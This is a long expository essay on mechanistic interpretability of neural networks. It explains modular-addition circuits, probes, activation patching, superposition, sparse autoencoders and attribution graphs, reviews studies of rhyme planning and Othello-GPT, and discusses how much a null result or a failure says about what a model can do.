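Here w is the angle between neighbouring numbers. The extra factor in the Pizza formula shrinks all the scores when a and b are far apart on the circle.

To see which formula applied, Zhong and colleagues reduced the networks to one circle at a time. In the network with constant attention, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the scores and the Clock formula for 75%. With one circle, this network got 33% of the sums right, and it failed at particular distances between a and b, as the Pizza formula predicts. With three circles it got 91% right, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The network with ordinary attention got every sum right with three circles. Some other networks ran several imperfect Pizzas in parallel, and some used shapes that were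 not circles.

The later paper *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that both methods are versions of one more general procedure, in which each frequency narrows the answer down to a group of candidates and the right answer is the one that belongs to every group. The Chinese remainder theorem works the same way. If a positive whole number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it can only be 10. The paper compares the Clock and the Pizza to two programs that search a network of links in the same order but store their data in different kinds of list.

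Most of the same group went further in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, December 2025). They downloaded two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and looked at the neurons of each frequency together. The supposed Clock network had the same disc-shaped pattern as the Pizza network. After comparing 703 trained networks, they concluded that the Clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

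This claim seems too strong to accept yet. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (November 2026) applies one of Zhong and colleagues' measures to a new set of networks and finds that their scores hardly depend on the distance between the two numbers, as the Clock formula predicts. It also shows that the wrong formula can fit well. On artificial data made with either formula, the wave patterns of the other still explained 81% of the variation.

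This dispute is partly about words, since people can reasonably disagree about how much detail belongs to a "procedure", and partly about facts that researchers can settle by examining more networks. Nobody in the dispute thinks the networks look up their answers, and everyone finds waves of a few frequencies. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports that the frequencies a network ends up with depend on its random starting values.

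### Reading activations and changing them

Nobody can start on a language model in quite this way, because there is no short formula for what it is supposed to compute. Researchers usually begin with a narrower question, such as whether the activations at some point contain a particular piece of information. To answer it they train a probe, which in its simplest form is a logistic regression on the list of activations h:

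p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here w·h is the weighted sum of the activations. To test whether the activations carry information about whether a sentence's subject is plural, a researcher runs thousands of labelled sentences through the model, records h for each, and fits w and b so that p is close to 1 for plural subjects and close to 0 for singular ones. If the probe also works on new sentences, the information is in the activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a burst of such studies between 2016 and 2019, which found information about parts of speech, sentence length and much else.

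A model can contain information that it doesn't use. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that only writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many tokens ahead, though the task needs no planning. For this reason, *Where's the Plan?* (2026), a study of rhyming couplets, uses two standards. A place in the model meets the weaker standard if a probe can read the coming rhyme there. It meets the stronger one only if replacing the activations there with those from a couplet with a different rhyme makes the model write that rhyme.

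Meeting the stronger standard takes an intervention. The simplest kind is ablation, which removes something. To remove a direction d of length 1 from the activations, a researcher calculates

h′ = h − (h·d)d

and lets the rest of the model run on h′. If h is (3, 4) and d is (1, 0), then h′ is (0, 4): the model has lost whatever the first number told it and kept the second. Nanda and colleagues did this with ten directions at once.

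Activation patching replaces activations instead of removing them. Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" with Paris and "The capital of Italy is" with Rome. A researcher runs both prompts, then runs the French one again with some activations copied from the Italian run. Before a model turns its results into probabilities, it gives each token a raw score, or logit, so the researcher can compare the score of Rome minus the score of Paris in the three runs:

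share recovered = (patched − French) / (Italian − French)

In a made-up example, the difference is −6 on the French prompt, 6 on the Italian prompt and 3 after patching. Patching moves the difference by 9 of the 12 points between the two prompts, so the share is 75%, and the copied activations carry most of what makes the model answer Rome. Patching gives much stronger evidence than a probe, but it can also mislead, for instance when the copied activations don't fit with the model's other activations.

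### Why single neurons are hard to read

All these methods require choosing which parts of the network to examine. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because most neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction that involves many neurons.

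*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrates this with a network that has to pass five features through two numbers. When the features often occur together, the network keeps the two most important and drops the rest. When each is rare, it keeps all five and arranges them like the corners of a regular pentagon, 72° apart.

If one feature is present at strength 1, the measurement is 1 along its own direction, 0.31 along the two neighbouring directions, and −0.81 along the other two. A neuron that ignores everything up to 0.31 will detect the right feature and nothing else. But if two features 144° apart are present together, each measures only 0.19, so the neuron misses both. The absent feature between them measures 0.62, so the neuron wrongly detects it. The scheme therefore works only if such combinations are rare.

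A space with more dimensions has far more room for feature directions, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, describes as "almost orthogonal", or almost at right angles. GPT-3 represents each token with 12,288 numbers, and two random directions in a space of that size typically overlap by only about 0.009, compared with 0.31 for neighbours in the pentagon. A model can therefore represent many more features than it has dimensions, with little interference. However, one neuron then takes part in many features, so a researcher learns very little by looking at that neuron alone.

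### Separating the features

If the features overlap, researchers need to find the directions. One tool for this is a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that they train on the activations of the model they are studying. It turns the activations h into a much longer list z, and then tries to rebuild h from z:

z = f(W₁h + b₁)

h′ = W₂z + b₂

The function f sets small or negative values to zero. Training adjusts W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ to keep this penalty low:

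penalty = ‖h − h′‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + |z₃| + …)

The first term is the error in rebuilding h. The second term penalizes every active entry of z, and the researchers choose λ to set how strong the penalty is.

The pentagon shows why the second term is necessary. The point that stands for the feature at 72° can be described as that one feature at strength 1, or as the sum of the features at 0° and 144°, each at strength 1.62. Both descriptions rebuild the point without error, so the first term is the same for both. The second term is λ for the right description and 3.24λ for the wrong one, so training favours the description with fewer and weaker features. This assumes that the model really does use only a few features at a time.

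A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the model. A transcoder uses nearly the same formulas, but it takes what goes into an MLP block and predicts what comes out, so its features describe a step of the computation. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a version in which a feature can contribute to the output of its own layer and all later ones. Their penalty for training it is

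penalty = Σ ‖ŷ − y‖² + λ Σ tanh(c‖W‖a)

In the first sum, over the layers, y is the real output of the MLP block and ŷ is the prediction. In the second, over all the features, a is how active a feature is and ‖W‖ is the size of what it adds to the output when active. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so the second sum is close to the number of active features, and it barely grows when an already very active feature becomes more active. The largest transcoder the researchers trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which only about a hundred are active on any one token.

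To find out what a feature stands for, researchers read the texts that activate it most strongly and look at which output tokens it makes more likely. Some features have an obvious label, such as one for the word "digital", but others still respond to a mix of unrelated things. For example, Ameisen and colleagues found a feature that was active on a prompt about the basketball player Michael Jordan but responds even more strongly to the word "synergy".

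They also tested how much of the model the transcoder captures by replacing all the MLP blocks with it. In a small 18-layer model, this changed the most likely next token on half of the test prompts. The test was harder than ordinary text because they had left out prompts on which the model was wrong or very confident.

### Tracing one answer

For a single prompt, researchers can correct the substitute so that it gives exactly the same output as the model. They add the transcoder's errors back in as fixed amounts, and they keep the attention pattern, meaning which tokens the model copies information from, as it was in the original run. With those parts fixed, each feature affects later ones in direct proportion to its own activity, and the influence of feature s on feature t is

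influence = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

If feature s has an activation of 4 and the weight from s to feature t is 0.5, then s adds 2 to the input of t. The input of t is the sum of all such influences, and t becomes active if that sum passes its threshold. An attribution graph is a diagram that shows these influences as arrows, from the words of the prompt through the features to the output. The full graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues remove the least important parts. The smaller graph typically keeps a tenth of the features and explains 20% less of the behaviour. A person then groups features with similar roles.

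One example uses an invented organisation, so the model could not have memorised its abbreviation. Given the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model completed the abbreviation with "DAG". In the graph, features for the words Digital, Analytics and Group lead to features for writing D, A and G in the right positions, and these lead to a feature for writing "DAG".

The graph describes the corrected substitute, which could reach the same output as the model through different steps. The graph is therefore a hypothesis about the model, and the researchers test it by intervening in the model itself. In this example, they reversed the features for one word at a time. This weakened the features for the matching letter, and reversing either Digital or Analytics also weakened the features for writing "DA", as expected from the graph.

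Because the attention pattern is fixed, this kind of graph shows what information moved from one token to another but not why. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method a few months later to explain attention patterns as well.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku rhymes

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, can prepare a rhyme even though it produces one token at a time. They asked for a rhyming couplet and gave the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

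*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) sets out two ways a model could write a rhyming line. It could improvise, writing one plausible word after another and looking for a rhyme only at the end of the line. Or it could plan, in which case a representation of "rabbit" is active before the line begins and affects the words that lead up to it. Anthropic reported in a summary of the work that the researchers expected improvisation. If they were right, the features important for choosing "rabbit" should have been active near the end of the second line.

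They traced the graph back from the word "rabbit" and found an important group of features much earlier, on the line break between the two lines. The main path went like this:

1. On "it", the last word of the first line, features for rhymes with that sound were active.
2. These activated features for possible last words on the line break, among them "rabbit" and "habit".
3. At the end of the second line, the features for "rabbit" activated others that made the model write the word.

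The graph for the word "like", in the middle of the line, included the same "rabbit" features. These activated comparison features, which usually appear before phrases such as "like a".

The researchers tested this hypothesis in several ways. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features on the line break, the model rewrote the line as "His hunger was a powerful habit". The last word was now the other candidate, and the earlier words had also changed, since a comparison no longer suited the ending. They also suppressed both candidates and added a feature for "green", taken from a different poem. This made "green" a likely last word when they did it on the line break, but making the same change on any other token had no effect. If the feature just made the model more likely to write "green" wherever it was active, a change close to the end of the line should have worked at least as well.

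They then tried the method on 25 randomly chosen poems, adding the feature for "rabbit" or "green" to each. The model ended its line with the corresponding word in 70% of cases. One poem began "The silver moon casts its gentle light", which the model originally followed with a line about "the peaceful night". With the "green" feature added, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with the "rabbit" feature, it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". The new lines no longer rhyme, but they make sense and lead naturally to their last words. In another poem, the model wrote about "a timid hare" when the "rabbit" feature was added, which suggests that the feature represents something a little broader than the word.

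The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they looked at. In the other half, the model may not plan, or the transcoder may have missed the features. They also say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples come from these successes. The experiments show that Claude 3.5 Haiku planned the end of some lines, but not how often it does so.

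### Do other models plan their rhymes?

Outsiders can't repeat the experiment because Anthropic doesn't publish the model's parameters. But in May 2025 the company released software for making attribution graphs of models whose parameters are public (Anthropic, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025), and several groups have since tested rhyming in such models.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, used a simpler method on 23 language models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They collected first lines that end in one sound, as in "pain", and others that end in a different sound, as in "sick". For each group, they averaged the activations on the last word or the line break. They then multiplied the difference between the two averages by 1.5 and added it to the activations on that one token of a new poem. In almost all the models, the second line then rhymed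 with the new sound about as often as the model normally produced a rhyme.

This alone doesn't prove that the models plan. Most of them responded clearly only to a change on the last word of the first line, and such a change might just give the model wrong information about the sound it has to match later. To address this, the researchers removed the first line and the last word of the second, so nothing showed that the text came from a rhyming poem, and had the model supply the missing word. It chose a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words of the line must already have been leading towards that rhyme.

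In one model, Gemma 2 9B from Google, Maar and colleagues also found part of the mechanism. Attention consists of several units called heads, which work side by side and copy different information. After a first line about a house of "sturdy, reddish brick", the model's preferred ending for the second was "every trick". When the researchers steered the poem towards the sound of "pain", it preferred "sun and rain". They then stopped steering and copied in the steered activations of just two heads. The score for the new ending minus the score for the old one was −2.6 originally, 5.48 with steering and 4.61 with the two heads, so the share recovered was

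(4.61 + 2.6) / (5.48 + 2.6) = 0.89

The first word of the new ending went from about 13 times less likely than the first word of the old ending to 100 times more likely. In three other couplets, the two heads recovered 93%, 66% and 59% of the effect. The same heads contributed little when the model was answering questions, so this part of the mechanism seems specific to rhyme.

Hanna and Ameisen reached a more negative conclusion about couplets. They made attribution graphs for Alibaba's Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. They counted something as planning only if a representation of a later word caused the model both to write that word and to choose earlier words that suit it. The largest model met this standard on a very short task. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", it writes "an" because the next word will be "accountant". Features for "accountant" were active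 before the model wrote either word, and switching them off made "an" less likely. When a model had wrongly preferred "a", strengthening such features fivefold made "an" much more likely. When the same models wrote couplets, they often had features for the rhyme early on, but Hanna and Ameisen found no sign that these features shaped the rest of the line.

Maar and colleagues, whose study included Qwen-3 models, did find such an effect. The difference may come from the methods. Steering with an average changes everything in the activations that goes with a sound, while a graph picks out individual features, and a transcoder can miss some of them. The effect they found may also be real but small. We don't yet know how common this kind of planning is, though the experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku don't depend on the answer.

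The networks were already using these procedures before researchers found them. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Haiku in October 2024 and published the study of its rhymes in March 2025. During those five months, nobody could have said how the model found its rhymes, and many people would have guessed, as the researchers did, that it chose them at the last moment. The network that added modulo 113 is a clearer example. Its circles formed over thousands of training passes while its test results barely improved, so even someone checking its answers throughout would have seen no sign of the circles.

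## What follows when a model fails, or when a search inside it finds nothing?

A null result is a failure to find what one was looking for. People who say that a language model "does not understand" something usually rely on a null result, most often a wrong answer. But a model can give wrong answers even when it contains a working procedure, as the network that adds modulo 113 did during training. Searches inside a model can also miss things, as the conflicting studies of rhyming couplets suggest.

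A search that finds nothing can be good evidence of absence if it covered most of the places where the thing could be, as when someone empties a kitchen drawer and doesn't find the keys. Jaynes was right, though, that such a search isn't proof. He argued that no experiment could demonstrate that an event has no cause, because the most anyone could report is that they found none. He expected physicists to admit that they hadn't looked, because their theory implied that there was nothing to find.

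### How much a null result is worth

The value of a null result depends on two numbers. The detection rate d is the probability that a test finds a mechanism that is there, and the false-alarm rate f is the probability that it reports one that isn't. If p is the probability we gave the mechanism before the test, Bayes's theorem gives the probability that it is present although the test found nothing:

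p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose we start at 50% and the false-alarm rate is 5%. With a test that detects the mechanism 30% of the time, the result is

(0.5 × 0.70) / (0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.42

With a test that detects it 95% of the time, it is

(0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.05

A researcher could truthfully write "we found no evidence of the mechanism" after either test, but the weak test should hardly change our minds, while the strong one should make us nearly sure that the mechanism is absent.

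| Detection rate | Probability of the mechanism if the test finds nothing | Probability if the test finds something |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 42% | 86% |
| 95% | 5% | 95% |

With the weak test, we therefore learn much more from a success than from a failure. Ten weak tests that all find nothing would bring the probability down to about 5%, the same as one strong test, but only if they fail independently. A model may fail ten questions in the same awkward format for the same reason, in which case the ten failures provide little more evidence than one.

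People who report failures seldom know the test's detection rate. They can estimate it by running the test on a system known to have the mechanism, much as someone might check a metal detector by burying a coin.

### Wrong answers

Gwern Branwen's *GPT 3* (2020), a long record of experiments with OpenAI's model of that year, argues in a heading that "Sampling Can Prove The Presence Of Knowledge But Not The Absence". Sampling here means having the model write answers. In one example, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis searched for questions that GPT-3 would get wrong. They used the model through AI Dungeon, an adventure game whose makers had trained their version further on game stories. Douglas Summers-Stay later gave the failed questions to GPT-3 itself, and it solved half of them.

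Small changes to a prompt also had large effects. GPT-3 was much better at arithmetic when the numbers contained commas. It translated from French worse when the prompt included ten worked examples than when it included none. Branwen concludes that the question is whether any prompt works.

Taken literally, this standard is too generous. If a model without the ability has a 5% chance of passing with any one prompt, and the prompts are independent, the chance that at least one of twenty works is

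1 − 0.95^20 = 0.64

A prompt that someone finds after many attempts must also work on new questions. It must not contain the answer or do the hard part of the task for the model.

Psychologists have long dealt with a similar problem in people and animals by distinguishing competence, what a system can do, from performance, what it does on a particular occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of babies, who drop their favourite toys as if they knew nothing about gravity. But babies have poor control of their hands. In experiments, they look longer at objects that float in the air than at objects that rest on a surface, which suggests that they expected the floating ones to fall.

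Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, observe that researchers apply this distinction to language models mostly in one direction. Researchers readily suspect that a model succeeded without the ability in question, but not that it failed despite having it. A test can cause such misleading failures by adding demands to the task. For example, a researcher can ask a model which sentence is better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", and tell it to reply with 1 or 2. Alternatively, the researcher can compare the probabilities that the model gives to the two sentences. Hu and Frank found that comparing probabilities often gives better results. Asking the question also requires the model to make an explicit judgement about grammar, which people can fail to do even in a language they speak well.

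*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar example from false-belief tests, which ask, for instance, where a character will look for an object that someone else has secretly moved. A model that hasn't learned to follow instructions may be unable to answer in the required format but give the right ending a higher probability than the wrong one.

Comparisons with people can be unfair in the same way. Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. But the people, unlike the models, had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had been tested on.

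A model may also fail because it has too little computation. The experimental model Huginn-0125 can run the same layers repeatedly before it produces a word. Given a sentence about someone who needed larger jars because the ____ were too big, it chose "jars" after a few repetitions and the correct "glow sticks" after more. The parameters and the sentence were the same each time, so a researcher who had allowed only a few repetitions would have wrongly concluded that the model couldn't solve the problem.

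The danger of this reasoning is that a determined defender can excuse every failure. One dispute concerns puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell found that models got worse at these when the alphabet was scrambled, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions, which language models do badly. Their reply is reasonable because it can be tested. A model with a reliable way to count should solve the scrambled puzzles, and if it still fails, poor counting does not explain the failure. Millière and Rathkopf regard looking inside the model as the most direct way to settle such disputes.

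### The case of 9.11

Transluce's researchers used English descriptions of Llama 3.1 8B's neurons to find out why the model called 9.11 larger than 9.9. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) had produced a description of every neuron in the model for *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, and the descriptions matched a human expert's on automatic measures of quality. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, the researchers looked for the neurons that were most active, especially on the word "bigger". Suppressing the neurons for dates and Bible verses corrected the answer.

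The model gave the right answer without new information or further training. A natural explanation is that it already had what it needed to compare the two decimals, but the units for dates and verses pushed it towards the other answer. Millière and Rathkopf call this mechanistic interference. They give as an example the network that adds modulo 113, whose memorised answers continued to spoil its results after it had formed the circles.

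But the question has only two plausible answers, so suppressing whatever favoured 9.11 could make the model answer 9.9 even if nothing in it compared the sizes. A single corrected answer can't rule this out. To check, researchers could ask about 9.9 and 9.95 with the same units suppressed. A model that compares decimals should choose 9.95, but one that has only stopped favouring the longer number need not.

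The mistake also depends on how the question is formatted. Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, gave the same model the question with 9.8 in place of 9.9. The model was wrong in all 1,000 runs with a "Q:" and "A:" layout, and right in all 1,000 with a plainer one. Sandoval had switched off the random choice of words, so the model did practically the same calculation each time and the repeated runs add little evidence. Still, the difference between the layouts refutes the claim that this model always treats 9.11 as the larger number.

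### Facts that a model doesn't state

A model may fail to state a fact even when its activations carry information about it. Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for such facts in three models with public parameters. For each question they collected several right and wrong answers and calculated

K = (pairs in which the right answer ranks above the wrong one) / (all pairs of a right and a wrong answer)

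Researchers ranked possible answers to questions in two ways, by the probabilities that the model gave them and by a probe that read the model's activations. Each method's score was the share of pairs of right and wrong answers in which it ranked the right one higher. For example, a question with two acceptable wordings of the right answer and ten wrong answers has 20 pairs, and a method that ranks 18 of them correctly scores 0.9. The probe scored about 40% higher on average. In some cases, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

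If something prevents a model from producing an answer it has learned, each attempt has nearly the same tiny chance of success. Asking again, even a thousand times, then adds almost no evidence about whether the model has learned the answer.

It is less clear whether we should call this knowledge. Many people who can't recall the capital of Australia can pick Canberra from a list, and we would say they half know it. The probe may also be detecting whether an answer is generally plausible, such as whether it sounds like the name of a capital, rather than the particular fact. The result shows that the model's activations contain more than we would infer from its wrong answers, but not that the model could use all of it.

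### Black and white, or mine and theirs

One of the clearest cases of a misleading search inside a network involves Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network called Othello-GPT on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. The network received only the names of the squares in the order they were played, without the rules or any view of the board. After training, the move it ranked highest was illegal only 0.01% of the time, down from 93%. Memorisation doesn't explain this, because a second network, trained without any of the games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves,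 erred only 0.02% of the time.

To see whether Othello-GPT kept track of the board, the researchers trained probes to read from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which only add up weighted activations, were wrong at least 20% of the time, barely better than their 27% error rate on a network with random parameters. If the researchers had stopped there, they could have reported that Othello-GPT had no useful representation of the board.

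Li and colleagues then tried probes with an extra layer. The error fell to 1.7% on the trained network, compared with about 25% on the random one. They also changed the activations so that the probe read one disc as the opposite colour. The network's predictions then mostly matched the legal moves on the altered board, even when that board could never arise in a real game. They concluded that the network represented the board, but not in a simple linear form.

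Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that earlier linear probes had failed because they were trained to detect the wrong property. Linear probes for whether a disc was black or white never got above 75.0% accuracy, while those for whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours") reached up to 99.6%.

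The reason is a matter of simple algebra. Let s be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The disc's colour is then

c = s × t

where 1 means black and −1 means white. If the activations contain s and t separately, a linear probe can read either one but can't multiply them. To answer "black", it would have to respond when s and t agree and stay silent when they differ. This is the mirror image of the task of detecting exactly one active input, which no single unit can do. An extra layer solves both.

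The algebra also explains the 75% accuracy. The board starts with four discs and gains one with each move, so it is about half full on average over a game. A probe that recognises every empty square but guesses the colour of every disc will be right on the empty half and on half of the rest, or about three quarters of the squares.

Nanda and colleagues checked their explanation by intervening. They took the direction d that their probe used for "mine" and added a multiple of it to the activations in each layer:

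h′ = h + αd

This made the network treat an opponent's disc as the player's own. The network's top predictions then had an average of 0.10 errors when compared with the legal moves on the altered board, against 2.72 without the change. They also found attention heads that attended only to every second move, which would pick out a single player's moves.

The researchers had labelled the discs black or white, as a spectator sees them, so the linear probe's detection rate was close to zero and better data would not have helped. For a network that must find legal moves for either player, storing which discs belong to the player whose turn it is is more convenient than storing their colours. The researchers in the first study had not considered this possibility, so they could not have included it in an estimate of how thorough their search was.

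In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello moves and found that all of them had also learned the layout of the board. But the board doesn't fully explain what Othello-GPT does. From about the middle of the game, the network more and more often worked out the legal moves before the layer where the probes could read the complete board. Late in a game most empty squares are legal moves, so Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network may also use a simpler method that needs only part of the board.

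### Evidence that something is missing

Despite these cases, a failure can be good evidence that an ability is missing if the test has a high detection rate. Firestone describes a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, whose failure to speak proved little because chimpanzees don't have the right vocal tract for English. Researchers therefore raised Nim among people and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never its grammar. This was much better evidence that he lacked the ability, because his vocal tract couldn't explain the failure.

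Firestone finds a similar case among the image-recognition networks of the time. Kim and colleagues trained nine of them to tell whether two simple shapes were the same or different, and all did about as well as chance. On one version of the task, people needed six examples, while the best network had learned nothing useful from a million. The networks could solve other tasks with similar pictures, and they had to choose between only two labels. Ducklings and bees manage comparable tasks, so success doesn't depend on being human. It is hard to think of anything else that could have hidden the ability, so the networks probably lacked it. That conclusion applies to networks of that design, and Firestone accepts that another test might still overturn it.

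Branwen, who warned against trusting failures, also reports one that deserves some trust. GPT-3 failed at parity, the task of telling whether a string of digits contains an odd or even number of ones. Branwen looked at the probabilities it gave to 0 and 1, which stayed almost exactly equal however many examples the prompt contained. Even a slight ability to learn the task from examples should have made them differ a little, so this test could have detected an ability too weak to show up in the answers.

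When a child passes a test designed for adults, we can draw conclusions from the result because we know that the child's brain is like an adult's. Grzankowski (2024), in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, points out that we have no such knowledge about language models. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis and colleagues (2025) tested what happens without it. A few exam questions are enough to test students because students misunderstand a concept in familiar ways, so anyone who answers the key questions correctly has usually grasped it, but models may misunderstand it in ways that no person would.

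The researchers asked models to define concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to use them. The models gave correct definitions about 94% of the time, but often failed to recognise or produce examples. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. When asked to fill in a missing word in such a poem, it chose one that didn't rhyme, then correctly said that the word didn't rhyme.

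An unfamiliar term or a confusing prompt probably didn't cause this failure, since the model explained the term and judged its own answer correctly. The correct judgement also shows that information about the rhyme was available to the model. The model seems to lack a single understanding of rhyme that guides every use of the concept. The evidence supports this claim better than the broader claim that the model doesn't understand rhyme.

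Vafa and colleagues (2025) looked for a missing law of physics in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a network on simulated orbits until it predicted the planets' next positions very accurately. Newton explained such orbits with a force between two masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

A little extra training should have been enough for a network using this law to predict the forces, but this network predicted them badly. When the researchers searched for a formula that fitted its predictions, they got a different nonsensical formula for each sample of solar systems.

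This is fairly strong evidence that the network didn't use Newton's law, because the extra training would probably have revealed the law if it had. The evidence would be stronger if a network known to use the law passed the same test. It isn't evidence that the network computed nothing or had memorised the orbits. Kepler described how planets move along ellipses decades before Newton explained why, and astronomers could use his rules to predict positions without knowing about the force. The network may have used a regularity like Kepler's, or several that work in different situations. The same study found that networks trained on Othello seemed to group boards by which moves were legal, even when the boards differed. This fits the finding that Othello-GPT doesn't always need the complete board.

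*Insofar As I Think LLMs "Don't Really Understand Things"*, the 2025 essay, made a more general claim about what models lack. It compared a language model to someone with a bag of small photographs who never assembles them into one picture. Its main evidence was the author's observation that models would define a symbol in a proof and later use it as if it meant something else. Someone working from a single picture of the whole argument would be unlikely to do this. The essay, which took a deliberately sceptical view, suggested that such a model could not do any task that required combining information from too many separate pieces.

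Some readers replied that people do the same. One had played a strategy game for dozens of hours before noticing that two of their rules of thumb contradicted each other. Another pointed out that users constantly restart conversations with a model, and that a person who had the same debate a hundred times, with their memory wiped each time, would also look shallow. The author conceded that larger models seemed to keep bigger pieces consistent, but thought that people could notice and repair contradictions without a larger brain.

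The claim failed within a year as a forecast about long proofs. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of AI agents under one researcher wrote it in 11 days, according to the company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026). A proof checker ties each symbol to one definition and rejects any step that uses it differently, so the finished proof can't contain the mistake the essay describes. Models still made other mistakes. Retraction Watch reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had withdrawn three of 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model because of a sign error.

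The proof of Fermat's theorem is weaker evidence about what happens inside one model, because the agents could use the checker to find and correct their contradictions. One of the essay's readers had suggested a simpler aid, a running list of definitions that the model would have to consult at every step. Another reader proposed a more direct test of the original claim, in which the sentences of two proofs that use the same letters for different things are shuffled together and a model has to sort them back into two coherent proofs. A model that only matches neighbouring pieces should mix up the two proofs, even if it can write either one with a checker to correct it.

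## How can an explanation be shown to fit the model and not the reader's expectations?

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and describe a mechanism that isn't in the model. This is the first form of Jaynes's mind projection fallacy, in which people treat something they imagined as a property of the world. The mistake is easy to make with language models because people readily see patterns in text, and a large network has billions of places to look for them.

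### One neuron with three meanings

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) wanted to know what single neurons stood for in the last layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. They ran many sentences through the model and read the ones that activated a neuron most strongly. Among 164,246 questions from Quora, those that activated neuron 221 most strongly were about the meaning of songs.

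They then tried other collections of text. In Wikipedia passages, the same neuron was most active on sentences that began with a date, including one about a football club's stadium plans. In novels, it was most active on sentences where characters pulled documents, business cards or walkie-talkies out of bags and pockets.

To see how common this was, two people read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set was a top ten or a random selection. Both saw a pattern in 80% of the sets that most activated a neuron and in 14% of the random sets. But they also saw a pattern in 82% of the sets that most activated a random direction, meaning an arbitrary mixture of neurons, so the patterns were not good evidence that individual neurons had meanings. Across the four collections, a single neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average.

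BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences that lie furthest in any direction tend to be close together and to resemble one another. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region of the activation space, so the sentences furthest in a given direction share different features in different collections. The readers were right about what the sentences had in common, but they would have been wrong to conclude that the neuron detects questions about songs.

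### Donkey Kong transistors

Researchers can find out how often a method misleads by trying it on a system whose workings they already know. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard methods of brain research to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer. Engineers know what every part of this chip does, and a simulation reproduces all 3,510 of its transistors. Jonas and Kording had the simulated chip start the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

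Researchers removed one transistor at a time from a chip and checked whether each of three games would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The remaining 385 were necessary for some games but not for others. These transistors belong to circuits for simple operations, such as adding two binary digits, and aren't specific to any game, but someone who didn't know the chip might conclude from the results that some of them were specific to Donkey Kong.

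This experiment was an ablation, which researchers also use on language models. Each result was correct, since Donkey Kong doesn't start without certain transistors. But this only shows that the game depends on those transistors, and provides little information about what they do.

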